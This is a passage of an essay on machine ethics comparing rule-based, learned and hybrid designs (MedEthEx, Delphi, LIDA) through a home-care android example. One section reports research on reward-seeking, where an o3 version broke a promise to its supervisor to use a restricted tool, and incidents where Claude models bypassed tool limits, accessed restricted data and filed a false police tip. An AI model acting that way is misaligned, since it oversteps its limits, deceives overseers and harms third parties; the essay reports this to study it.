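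Ross proposed seven duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat others as they deserve, do good, avoid causing harm and improve oneself. He relied on intuition to resolve conflicts between these duties, but a machine needs a procedure for doing so. Anderson and colleagues object that people relying on intuition could justify whatever they felt like doing by claiming that the duty that suited them was the most important.

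Their first attempt was W.D., a program named after Ross. It scored each action on the seven duties and combined the scores using a numerical weight for each duty. They came to think that fixed weights could not represent how duties interact, and their next program, MedEthEx, used a different method on a much smaller problem.

MedEthEx advises a health worker whose competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties apply: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. On nonmaleficence, for example, an action scores −2 if it is likely to cause severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 if it is likely to prevent such harm.

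For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. For a decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must sufficiently understand their condition and the likely results of going without treatment. They must also be sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, irrational fear or the effects of medication.

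### Learning a principle from four cases

Anderson and colleagues gave the program cases in which they believed ethicists agreed on the answer, rather than writing down how to balance these scores. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life because taking it would go against his long-standing religious beliefs. The right answer is to accept his refusal, since his decision is fully autonomous.

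The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It starts from the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other. Each example specifies which of two actions is better, and swapping the two produces a counterexample. The program adds conditions to its hypothesis until it covers all the examples and none of the counterexamples.

Under the resulting principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence.

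For the woman and her blood-pressure tablet, suppose that going without treatment is likely to do her some harm and that the tablet does nothing for her quality of life. An illustrative scoring would be:

| Duty | Accept refusal | Try again | Difference (try again minus accept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Beneficence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy, if her decision is not fully autonomous | +1 | −1 | −2 |
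| Autonomy, if her decision is fully autonomous | +2 | −1 | −3 |

The worker should accept the woman's refusal if it is fully autonomous and try again if it is not. The program does not judge whether it is autonomous, and the criteria for autonomy do not make this easy to judge. The woman refuses because the tablets make her dizzy, but "the effects of medication" are among the things that can make a decision less than autonomous. A user could therefore treat the dizziness, her best reason for refusing, as grounds for discounting the refusal.

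The same scores show why fixed weights fail. Let h be the weight on harm and a the weight on autonomy. If the woman's refusal is not fully autonomous, trying again scores higher only if 2h > 2a, so harm must weigh more than autonomy. In the antibiotic case, the differences are 4 on harm and −3 on autonomy, so accepting the refusal requires 3a > 4h even before counting any benefit of the drug. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, but a logical rule can handle both cases because it can make the importance of harm depend on whether the decision is autonomous.

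MedEthEx needed only four training cases to give the answers that ethicists endorsed in the other 14. But only 18 cases are possible, since each combines one of three levels of harm, one of three levels of benefit and one of two kinds of refusal. An ethicist could have written out all the answers in an afternoon. Under the learned principle, the worker should try again in seven of the 18 cases.

The 18 cases also omit much of what makes the woman's situation difficult. They do not include her wish to keep the fall from her daughter, because confidentiality is not one of the three duties. They seem to assume that the recommended treatment is safer, but if the tablets caused her fall, persuading her to take them might harm her.

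### From adviser to robot

*MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents its program as a first step towards machines that deal with patients in an ethically sensitive way. The next step was EthEl, an elder care system that uses the same principle to decide when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to report a refusal to the overseer, usually a doctor. EthEl reports the refusal where MedEthEx would recommend trying again.

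EthEl's scores change with time. The doctor enters the harm that a missed dose could do, the greatest benefit the medicine could bring, and how long it would take for that benefit to be lost. If a missed tablet could do harm at level 2 after 48 hours, and the risk rises steadily, it reaches level 1 after 24 hours. EthEl reminds the patient only when the scores favour it. If the patient ignores the reminder, EthEl calls the doctor only when the possible harm or loss of benefit becomes serious enough. This avoids nagging, which would violate the patient's autonomy.

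The Andersons put the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find the patient, bring the medicine, talk and email the doctor. They believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. *Robot Be Good* states the principle more simply. The robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This version omits the condition about full autonomy, perhaps because the article was for general readers. A robot that followed this wording literally would challenge the man who refused the antibiotic, which is the wrong answer in MedEthEx's training case.

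### Whose judgement the principle contains

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their system can learn a principle only as far as experts agree. They chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other fields. But for MedEthEx, they relied on the published views of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and on the project's own ethicist, whose views they considered representative. The score of 14 out of 14 therefore shows that the principle captures one body of opinion, but not that the opinion is right or that a wider panel would share it.

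Olson's deeper objection is that systems of this kind start from moral intuitions that people have listed in advance, and that they cannot question these intuitions. FULL was meant to avoid this, but somebody still has to choose the maxim. Both designs depend on human judgement, though at different points. MedEthEx needs experts to say which action is better and users to score the duties, while FULL needs someone to describe the act and supply the relevant facts.

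The Andersons can reply that their method at least makes the experts' judgement visible. They believed that nobody had stated the learned principle before, although ethicists had been following it. Once it is written down, a critic can look for a case where it fails, and the program can learn from that case. *GENETH* describes their later system, which generalises the method to other dilemmas. The system keeps each principle no more specific than the training cases require, and it can cite the clauses that led to a choice, which is an advantage over an expert's unexplained intuition.

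### Would Kant allow a Kantian android?

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that Kant's ethical theory would not permit researchers to build a machine that follows it. Researchers usually ask instead whether they can build an ethical theory into a machine.

In *Autonomous Reboot*, White sets out Tonkens's argument in order to answer it. Another formulation of the categorical imperative forbids treating a rational being merely as a means. A true Kantian agent would be rational and free, yet people want artificial moral agents for human purposes, such as nursing and war. Building one for those purposes would treat it merely as a means. Tonkens also thinks it hypocritical to give machines rules that forbid their own creation. In the worst case he describes, a Kantian android applies the rules to itself and concludes that its existence is morally abhorrent.

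Another difficulty is that a Kantian agent must be free to act wrongly, whereas machine ethicists, according to Tonkens, want a robot whose program leaves it no choice but to act ethically.

White replies that Kant's moral community, the "kingdom of ends", consists of rational beings who live under laws they make for themselves, and that nothing in it excludes machines. White argues that makers who act in good conscience and let the android exist as an end in itself do not violate the imperative. White also draws on Laszlo Versenyi, who argued in 1974 that it does not matter what kind of body a moral agent has. He thought that people able to create such agents might even have a duty to do so, but conceded that the agents could not be perfectly safe.

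This answers Tonkens's objection but creates a serious problem for the manufacturer. An android that existed as an end in itself could refuse to do the morning medicine round, and a company could hardly sell it.

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, use deontological ethics to address the problem of freedom. They argue that moral constraints come from within an autonomous agent. If so, a machine could be both free and bound by ethics. However, a principle installed by a programmer may not count as coming from within.

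Benossi and Bernecker (2022) suggest an easier solution in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*. They argue that a Kantian may prevent robots from becoming moral persons, as long as the intention is consistent with respect for human life and its rational nature. Designers could then use Kant's test in a machine that has no will of its own. When such a machine processes the formula Wills(karli, M), it manipulates symbols, and there is no rational being for anyone to misuse. I therefore do not call it a Kantian agent in Tonkens's sense.

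Tonkens's argument applies to full ethical agents in Moor's sense, but not to an android that only runs FULL or MedEthEx. Kant reserved moral worth for those who act from duty, and such an android would do what duty requires without acting from duty. Wallach and Allen had already accepted this limit when they set out to design machines that act as if they were moral agents.

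## Building towards goals through learning

### Competence before theory

If an android only has to act as a moral agent would, its designers may not need an ethical theory, and they may not have a usable one anyway. Fisher, List and colleagues reported in *Engineering Moral Machines*, from a 2016 seminar of philosophers, roboticists and computer scientists, that nobody had a complete formalisation of common-sense morality. A bottom-up designer can start without one, but needs a large collection of moral problems with good answers and a method that makes the machine better at producing such answers.

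Engineers already work this way on other problems. Fisher and colleagues compare moral training to teaching a program to recognise cancer cells in medical images. The program learns from examples, so nobody has to write down everything that makes a cell look malignant. Early AI researchers tried to put the rules of intelligence into logic, and their programs tended to fail on messy real-world input. Most later successes came from learning by example.

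The other precedent is children, who can know at four that they shouldn't snatch a toy, long before they can explain why. Most adults never adopt an ethical theory. Wallach suggests that a machine's education could follow the stages of moral development that the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg described. Machines might have an advantage, since their makers could copy one well-educated system instead of educating each android separately. Fisher and colleagues warn, however, that in the extreme case each different system would need its own training, which is slow and prone to error.

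The best argument for learning is that it can cope with situations no rule covers. MedEthEx had no place to enter the woman's wish to hide her fall from her daughter. A system that learns from descriptions in ordinary language can at least take in her whole story, and it may have learned from enough partly similar stories to respond sensibly.

### Evolving cooperation

Simulating evolution is one way to get moral behaviour without writing down moral rules. A program creates a population of agents, scores them on a task, copies the high scorers into the next generation with small random changes, and repeats. According to Wallach, the philosopher Peter Danielson and others have used such simulations to study how social values emerge among artificial life forms.

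A simple game shows how this could happen. Agents meet in pairs for ten rounds, and in each round both decide whether to help. Two helpers get 3 points each and two refusers get 1 each. If only one helps, the helper gets nothing and the refuser gets 5. Suppose some agents always refuse, while others, the reciprocators, help in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. Over ten rounds, two reciprocators score 30 each and two refusers score 10 each. When a reciprocator meets a refuser, it scores 9 and the refuser scores 14. If p is the proportion of reciprocators, the average scores are:

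reciprocator: 30p + 9(1 − p)

refuser: 14p + 10(1 − p)

The reciprocators do better once p exceeds 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Above that value they multiply, although nobody programmed a reward for fairness.

But if each pair meets only once, refusers do better at any value of p, so the designer's choice of game largely determines which "morality" evolves. The game also rewards helping those who can help back. An elderly patient who depends on her android has little to offer it in return and no good way to punish it, though her treatment matters most. Wallach adds that evolution is slow even when a generation takes seconds, and that it is unclear what goal an evolving moral agent should have.

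### Learning from cases and rewards

A designer who already knows which answers are right can supply them directly. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) lists the philosopher Marcello Guarini's 2006 work among bottom-up models. Guarini trained a neural network, a program that passes numbers through connected units and adjusts the strength of the connections when its answer is wrong. The network learned to sort cases of killing and letting someone die into acceptable and unacceptable without a stated principle. Guarini concluded that some cases can be sorted without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify a case. An android may also need to reclassify a case, for example when it learns that the tablets caused the fall.

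Reinforcement learning does not require a right answer for each case. After each reward, the machine updates its estimate of how good the action was. In the simplest version:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the machine learns. Suppose nurses watch a simulated refusal and give 1 point whenever the android asks the woman why she is refusing. With α at 0.1, the estimate for asking rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, and after twenty tries to about 0.88. If repeating the request gets no points, the estimate for repeating it stays at 0, and the android learns to ask why. Fuller versions also count the value of the situations an action leads to, so the android could learn that talking patiently with the woman today makes tomorrow's round easier.

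*Add values and stir*, which outlines possible routes to moral agency, gives the "fairness" grid worlds of Haas (2020) as an example. A grid world is a simple simulated board that an agent explores square by square. Researchers have also used a trained model of human moral judgement to steer game-playing agents away from harmful actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers what people value by observing what they do. An android could learn kindness this way by watching nurses on their rounds, but it would also learn from the short cuts they take.

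What the android learns to do then depends on the reward. If it earned a point for every tablet the woman swallowed, crushing one into her tea would score as well as persuading her to take it.

### Delphi

The best-known attempt to learn morality from human judgements is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in October 2021. A user types in a situation or a question, and it returns a short verdict such as "it's rude". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025) traces the idea to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could present many people with moral situations and look for the patterns behind their judgements.

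Jiang and colleagues started with a language model of 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that had been further trained on common-sense questions. Moral judgement often needs such knowledge. For example, a person has to know about live wires to see why it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. They then trained the model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements, made mostly by educated white Americans working online. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday situations, and the rest from three smaller collections, one of them about social bias.

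On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the human label 92.8 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 matched it 60.2 per cent of the time, or 82.8 per cent with examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 reached 79.5 per cent without examples. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence of how Delphi would compare with current models. Delphi also reached 86.9 per cent with only a thousandth of the training examples, which is a more durable result. The model probably contained much of what it needed before it was trained on these examples.

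Delphi also handled changes of context well. Its verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong", on killing a bear to save a child "it's okay", and on killing a bear to please a child "it's wrong" again. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this. When an added detail made people judge an act more or less harshly, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also matched the size of the change. The home-care android would need this skill when the woman mentions her fall.

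Still, 92.8 per cent is a modest score for a machine that acts. At that rate, an android facing ten such choices a day would get about five wrong every week. The test examples also came from the same collections as the training data, whereas the public asked whatever it liked. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi answered that spending $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children is okay, but that spending $15 billion is wasteful. Visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) later reported more than four million queries.

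Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team on another fault, Delphi's trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Delphi also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. To measure bias, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, and about 6 per cent of those that concerned social class or wealth.

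Replacing "have" with "should have" reduced the overall error rate from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original errors may therefore have been accurate reports of how the world treats poor people. More training on the kinds of question that the public demo had got wrong reduced the original error rate to 0.7 per cent.

The 2021 paper used the phrase "teaching machines moral sense". The 2025 version describes Delphi more accurately, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants. Delphi also gives verdicts without reasons. A daughter who asked it why it was wrong to ring her would be told only that "it's rude", whereas the Andersons' robot could cite the clause behind its choice.

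### Judgements without labels

If most of Delphi's knowledge was there before its moral training, researchers might be able to draw it out without collecting any judgements. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried this in January with four open models that had learned only to predict text. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of labels that hangs together best:

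1. The program gives a few cases random labels, true or false.
2. It proposes a label for another case, or a new label for an old one, and corrects any contradictions.
3. It scores the whole set. The score is Σ log P(labelᵢ | caseᵢ, all the other labelled cases), minus a penalty for contradictions. In words, a set scores well if the model could have predicted each label from the rest.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally when it falls, so that the search does not get stuck.

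On 2,024 cases from the Norm Bank, every model's resulting labels agreed with the human ones at least 81 per cent of the time. The smallest Llama model had done little better than chance when simply asked. Alizadeh and colleagues then trained the models on their own labels, and three of the four did slightly better than when trained on human labels.

The smaller Llama model's score rose from 65 to 86 per cent on everyday moral cases from another benchmark, but only from 52 to 60 per cent on cases labelled utilitarian. In those, the model had to pick the more pleasant of two experiences, so guessing would give about 50 per cent. An android has to make that sort of comparison when deciding whether a nurse's visit would upset the woman more than another morning of nagging.

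The method also reduced bias. On the 8,094 statements about rights, the error rate was about 12 per cent for the untuned models, about 10 per cent for ordinary chatbot versions and 4.1 per cent with the new method. Delphi, which was trained on many human labels, had an error rate of 1.3 per cent.

Learning without labelled examples still depends on people, because the models learned from human writing and Alizadeh and colleagues measured success by agreement with human judgements. Coherent labels can also be wrong, since a prejudice that runs consistently through a body of writing would make its labels easy to predict from one another. The finding does reduce the labelling that the bottom-up approach needs, and it weakens the Delphi team's claim that language models need explicit moral teaching.

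### What people judge right and what is right

Critics of Delphi object that a record of what people think is right cannot establish what is right. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat and colleagues (2021) question whether all the judgements in that record are moral ones. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is medical advice and hardly a moral judgement. Even "should I do my homework?" can be a question about what a person wants, what would serve their goals, or what the rules require, and only the last could count as ethical. Talat and colleagues also doubt that anyone could describe a representative sample of moral situations.

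Jiang and colleagues reply that they included both moral norms and other social norms because moral psychologists have found no coherent distinction between them. This may be harmless in a conversation about manners, but the difference matters when caring for a patient. "Skipping your blood-pressure tablets is bad" may be sound medical advice, but pressing a competent woman to take them is wrong. An android that had learned a single scale of good and bad could easily confuse the two judgements.

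Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out in *Taking Principles Seriously* that a conclusion about what anyone ought to do cannot validly follow from purely factual premises. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racist remarks. The fact that people talk this way does not show that a machine should. They apply the same reasoning to simulated evolution, since a norm can evolve without being valid.

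Choosing better people for a system to learn from is only a limited help. Kim and colleagues cite research in which unconscious biases affected people's moral decisions, and professional ethicists were about as vulnerable as everyone else. Designers need some independent principle even to decide which data are fit to use. Olson objected that MedEthEx could not question the intuitions it started from. The same objection applies to Delphi, though it started from 1.7 million judgements instead of four.

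The Delphi team can point out that they published the Norm Bank as a description of what certain people think, without endorsing it. This defends the research but not a manufacturer who puts such a model into an android, because the android will act on what those people think.

A better answer is to state the missing premise openly. Kim and colleagues concede that bottom-up methods can avoid the fallacy if ethical principles validate what the machine learns. They consider the premise that machines ought to share our values no matter what, and reasonably ask what could justify it. It is easier to defend the narrower premise that an android on a medicine round ought to respond in ways that experienced nurses would approve of. Hospitals already ask this of student nurses. This premise is a moral claim that people can debate, and the training data are then needed only to show what nurses approve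 of.

Ethical theories also depend on human judgement. One of the Andersons' tests for a good theory was agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and Rawls came to think that ethics has to "work from both ends", using principles to correct judgements and judgements to correct principles. So the objection establishes that most people's approval of something does not show that it is right, but it does not rule out learning from people whom designers have good reason to trust. In practice, the objection matters because those people can share errors. If nurses tend to dismiss old women's complaints of dizziness, an android that learned from them will probably do the same.

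### Learning the measure instead of the goal

Even with perfect teachers, the machine might learn the wrong lesson. Suppose two androids score equally well with the nurses, but one has learned to respond to the woman's wishes and health, and the other to do whatever nurses mark highly. Nobody can tell them apart while the nurses are marking, but they may behave very differently when no nurse will see what happens.

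This has happened in simpler systems, such as a game-playing program that earned a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI give this example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to know whether language models similarly learn to pursue the approval of their grader, the process that scores their answers in training. They call this reward-seeking.

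Good behaviour alone cannot reveal it, so they changed what the model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If f is some behaviour, the measure is:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the developer does not − rate of f when the developer wants f and the grader does not

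*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports results for versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without it. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. An earlier version broke its promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time, a gap of 16 points. A model that ignores its grader should have a gap of zero or less.

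On coding tasks, the gap between the grader and other authorities also tended to grow with training, while the gaps between those other authorities changed much less, so it is unlikely that the model was just becoming more obedient to everyone. The team checked the method on a different model that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests, and its average gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and no company would put one in a patient's home without it. But the result bears directly on the bottom-up approach. Each copy had learned that its grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted opposite things, and the late version's honesty depended largely on which of the two supposedly wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that more varied training would solve the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what its graders want will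 earn high marks in the new situations too.

There is also evidence from real use, though it is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted a form they should not have, accessed restricted data, or bypassed limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report, most cases involved what the company calls persistence, which means working around an obstacle when the model should have stopped.

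In the oddest case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it found a police form about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up sighting of someone "matching the description", though the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

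This doesn't prove that the models were seeking reward, since a model that had only learned to finish what it started would have done the same. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* goes further and argues that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, though the pattern is "still somewhat incoherent". For the woman with the tablets, the explanation matters less than the behaviour. Persistence is useful in a software agent, but a persistent carer would wear down a patient who has already said no.

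Defenders of learning can point out that theories have the same weakness. Utilibot would have protected the woman's vital signs and ignored her shame, because its designers had let a few measurements stand for her welfare. But anyone could read Utilibot's list of utilities and see what was missing. A trained network has no such list, so designers have to test for the substitution with experiments, as Højmark and colleagues did. The android's designers could, for example, tell one copy that the nurses reward an empty pill box and another that they reward an honest record of refusals, then see whether the two copies treat the woman differently.

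## Combining theory and learning

Stated principles are easy to inspect but omit relevant details. A trained network can take a patient's whole situation into account, but nobody can directly see what goals it has learned. Wallach and Allen concluded that sophisticated moral machines would probably need both. In a paper with the computer scientist Stan Franklin, they want to keep the flexibility of a bottom-up system while using top-down principles to evaluate its choices. They add that designers must specify how the two parts interact. This is the hard part, because the two will sometimes conflict and the designer must decide which one prevails.

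They do not prescribe a hybrid for every machine. Wallach had written earlier that the choice of approach depends on the criteria for success and the available technology.

MedEthEx was already a simple hybrid, since its designers chose three duties and it learned from cases how to balance them. But Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, find that most popular methods are still at one extreme, either top-down or bottom-up. They place learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, at the bottom-up end. They compare three ways to put a principle into a learning agent. A designer can build it into the reward, so that the android loses points for pressing a patient who has refused twice, though a large enough reward could outweigh that penalty. A designer can instead add a constraint, which forbids the android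 from pressing the patient whatever the reward. For a language model, the designer can write the principle as an instruction, as in a constitution.

### Virtue in words and in practice

*Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009), a chapter of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*, uses Aristotle's account of virtue as a model for combining theory and learning. It treats virtues as a hybrid because people can describe a virtue explicitly but seem to acquire it from the bottom up, through experience. A nursing manual might define patience as giving people time without giving up on them. A student who memorises this definition may become patient only after much practice with people who refuse or change their minds, if at all. The definition is still useful because a teacher needs some idea of patience to know which responses to praise.

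The chapter links this to connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network. Such a network stores what it learns across its connections, not as sentences, so its learning is more like a habit than a rule. The android's designers could describe patience and discretion in words, use the descriptions to mark its practice cases, and let a network learn the responses.

However, that android would still be a bottom-up machine by Wallach and colleagues' definition, because the description would only specify its task. A hybrid would also have to use the description when it acts, for instance by checking each proposed reply against it.

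Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, writes that researchers have recommended virtue ethics several times for artificial moral agents because it emphasises learning from experience and sensitivity to context, but that hardly anyone has tried to implement it. In a later thesis, Stenseke argues for developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work.

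Wallach and Vallor (2020), in *Moral machines: From value alignment to embodied virtue*, give virtue a larger role. "Value alignment" is the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Wallach and Vallor criticise a common approach to it for relying on concepts that suit computers, such as utility functions and preferences. These have no ethical significance in themselves, and a utility function could describe a poisoner's aims as precisely as a nurse's. They argue that we can be sure human-level AI will be safe and beneficial only if it embodies something like moral character. They consider such character a better long-term goal for safety research than value alignment.

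An android with an honest character would report refusals truthfully whatever its graders wanted, unlike the late version of o3, whose honesty depended largely on its grader. But engineers do not learn how to produce such a character by calling it a virtue.

### One cycle in LIDA

Wallach, Allen and Franklin developed the most detailed hybrid by adapting LIDA, a model of human cognition from Franklin's research group. LIDA grew out of IDA, a program that found new postings for US sailors. Both follow the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to place content in a central workspace. The winning content is broadcast to all the other processes, and Baars identifies it with the contents of consciousness. In LIDA, "conscious" means only that content has been selected and broadcast in this way.

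LIDA uses the same mechanisms for moral decisions as for any other decision. Each cycle takes about 300 milliseconds, and the cycles overlap, so five to ten occur every second. When the woman refuses her tablet, one cycle might run as follows.

1. Detectors pick out sounds and shapes, and perceptual memory recognises a refusal and a frown. These call up related memories, and small programs called codelets assemble everything into a model of the situation.
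2. Other codelets search the model, each for one kind of thing, such as signs of distress. Codelets with related findings form coalitions, and the strongest coalition wins the competition for attention.
3. LIDA broadcasts the winning content, say "she looks frightened", to the whole system. The main recipient is procedural memory, which stores templates for actions along with the contexts they suit and the results to expect.
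4. The templates that fit the broadcast become candidates, and LIDA selects one action, such as asking her what is wrong.

Learned feelings influence LIDA's choices during this cycle. LIDA represents each feeling as a node in perceptual memory that is either positive or negative and varies in strength. If pressing patients has often upset them, LIDA links pressing with a negative feeling and becomes less likely to select it. Feelings are its only source of motivation, so its values consist of these links and nobody has to write them down. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that the same process can produce prejudice by attaching negative feelings to anyone outside the agent's own group. They also leave open whether a number can serve the same function as a felt emotion.

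### Rules as objections

Most choices in LIDA take a single cycle. When a situation seems new, LIDA deliberates over many cycles, and it uses rules when it does so. The design follows the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described a decision as a contest among proposers, objectors and supporters. Codelets play these parts.

Wallach and colleagues give the example of an employee who wants to copy the office's Photoshop software onto a home computer. When the proposal to copy it comes to attention, LIDA starts a timer. Because LIDA associates copying with stealing, the proposal calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal" from long-term memory. An objector codelet brings the rule to attention, which stops the timer. A supporting thought, such as that most of the work would benefit the company, starts it again. If the timer runs out before another objection appears, LIDA almost always acts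 on the proposal.

A rule therefore affects the decision only if it wins attention. Proposals and objections both weaken each time they come up, and the timer gets shorter with each restart. This stops the android from deliberating forever, but it also lets a strong urge outlast a weak rule. Suppose the android's proposal to ring the daughter has a strength of 0.9 and its rule against breaking confidences has a strength of 0.5. If each loses a fifth of its strength every time it comes up, and can come up only while its strength is at least 0.3, the proposal can appear five times but the objection only three. The android will probably ring the daughter. If the rule started at 0.95, it could appear six times, and the android would probably keep the woman's secret.

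Wallach and colleagues expect serious prohibitions, such as the one against killing, to be strong because they are linked to feelings like shame and fear. But they concede that an agent of this kind, like a person, may act on a strong impulse without considering others. They describe LIDA itself as morally neutral.

LIDA can also turn a rule into a habit. After enough similar cases, it might form the narrower rule "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it" and link that to a negative feeling, which eventually stops the proposal to copy from arising. Here the design comes closest to Aristotle's account of virtue, because practice changes what the agent is inclined to do. LIDA also compares the result of each action with the expected result. If an android rang the daughter to reassure her and the call started a family quarrel, it would be less likely to ring next time.

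Very little of this moral design existed as working software. IDA and parts of LIDA ran, but in 2010 the researchers had not yet designed the codelets that would detect moral considerations. They had also postponed work on language, and LIDA had no theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to other people. An android without these could not have understood why the woman refused. In 2011 Wallach and colleagues wrote that LIDA was still not fully implemented, so their case for it rests on worked examples rather than test results.

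### Learning reasons from a judge

A newer design gives rules firmer control. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, adds a "reason theory" to a reinforcement learner. This is a set of default rules that link morally relevant facts to obligations. Each rule holds unless one with higher priority overrides it. The idea builds on the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons.

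In the thesis's example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and others may have fallen into the water, where they will drown unless the robot rescues them. Two default rules cover these facts:

δ₁: D → φ_R (someone is in the water, so rescue them)

δ₂: B → φ_C (someone is on the bridge, so do not push them off)

The care company's rules about reporting falls and keeping confidences conflict, but both could stay in the program as default rules. A priority order would determine which one the robot follows when it cannot meet both.

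The robot learns its rules and their order from a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system. Suppose it has no rule about drowning and drives past someone in the water. The judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule δ₁. This correction contains more information than a reward or a Delphi label because it identifies the fact that mattered. A nurse could tell the home-care android, "She fell, so you should have told me," and it would have a rule for later falls.

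Separate modules then make the robot's behaviour fit its obligations. For a prohibition, Dargasz suggests shielding, which blocks forbidden actions before the robot can take them. For a task such as a rescue, the robot can train a neural network to carry it out well. The reason theory determines whether the robot should attempt the rescue.

Dargasz built and tested a prototype in simulated bridge worlds. It learned rules from feedback and acted on the obligations it inferred, and Dargasz calls the results promising. The judge in these tests was a rule-based program, which is probably easier to learn from than nurses who disagree with one another. Dargasz also discusses how the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. For example, the android would apply a rule about falls equally to a bruised knee and a blow to the head unless someone taught it the difference.

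The priority order can only be as good as the judge. Dargasz suggests that a robot that has learned to rank rescue first could justifiably push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many ethicists would disagree, but they could at least see which ranking led to the push and correct it.

### Several principles in one machine

Dargasz avoids committing the robot to one ethical theory by teaching it individual reasons. In *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, Song and Yeung (2024) instead propose programming several theories into the machine as explicit rules. The machine learns to make the factual estimates that the rules need.

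The rules need different amounts of information. To maximise utility, the machine needs a probability and a numerical value for every possible outcome. A satisficing rule, which accepts any option whose expected outcomes are all good enough, needs only a threshold. A maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it needs only a ranking of outcomes. Song and Yeung's machine applies a rule only if all the information that rule needs is available or easy to obtain.

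Song and Yeung use the dilemma of whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. A rule against harming forbids the push. So does maximin, because the man might fail to stop the trolley, and then six people would die instead of five. Maximising utility could favour pushing him, but they expect that rule to apply less often in real life, where the probabilities are hard to calculate.

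This makes the choice of moral rule depend on what is easy to measure. If a better sensor reliably estimated the woman's risk of a stroke, the android might stop applying a rule that protects her choice and start maximising her welfare, although her right to decide would not have changed. Song and Yeung admit that the machine may sometimes apply a disastrous rule, or two rules that conflict. They reply that a machine with a single theory runs similar risks, and that nobody has shown which theory is correct. That is a fair argument for including several theories, but not for choosing between them based on what data are available.

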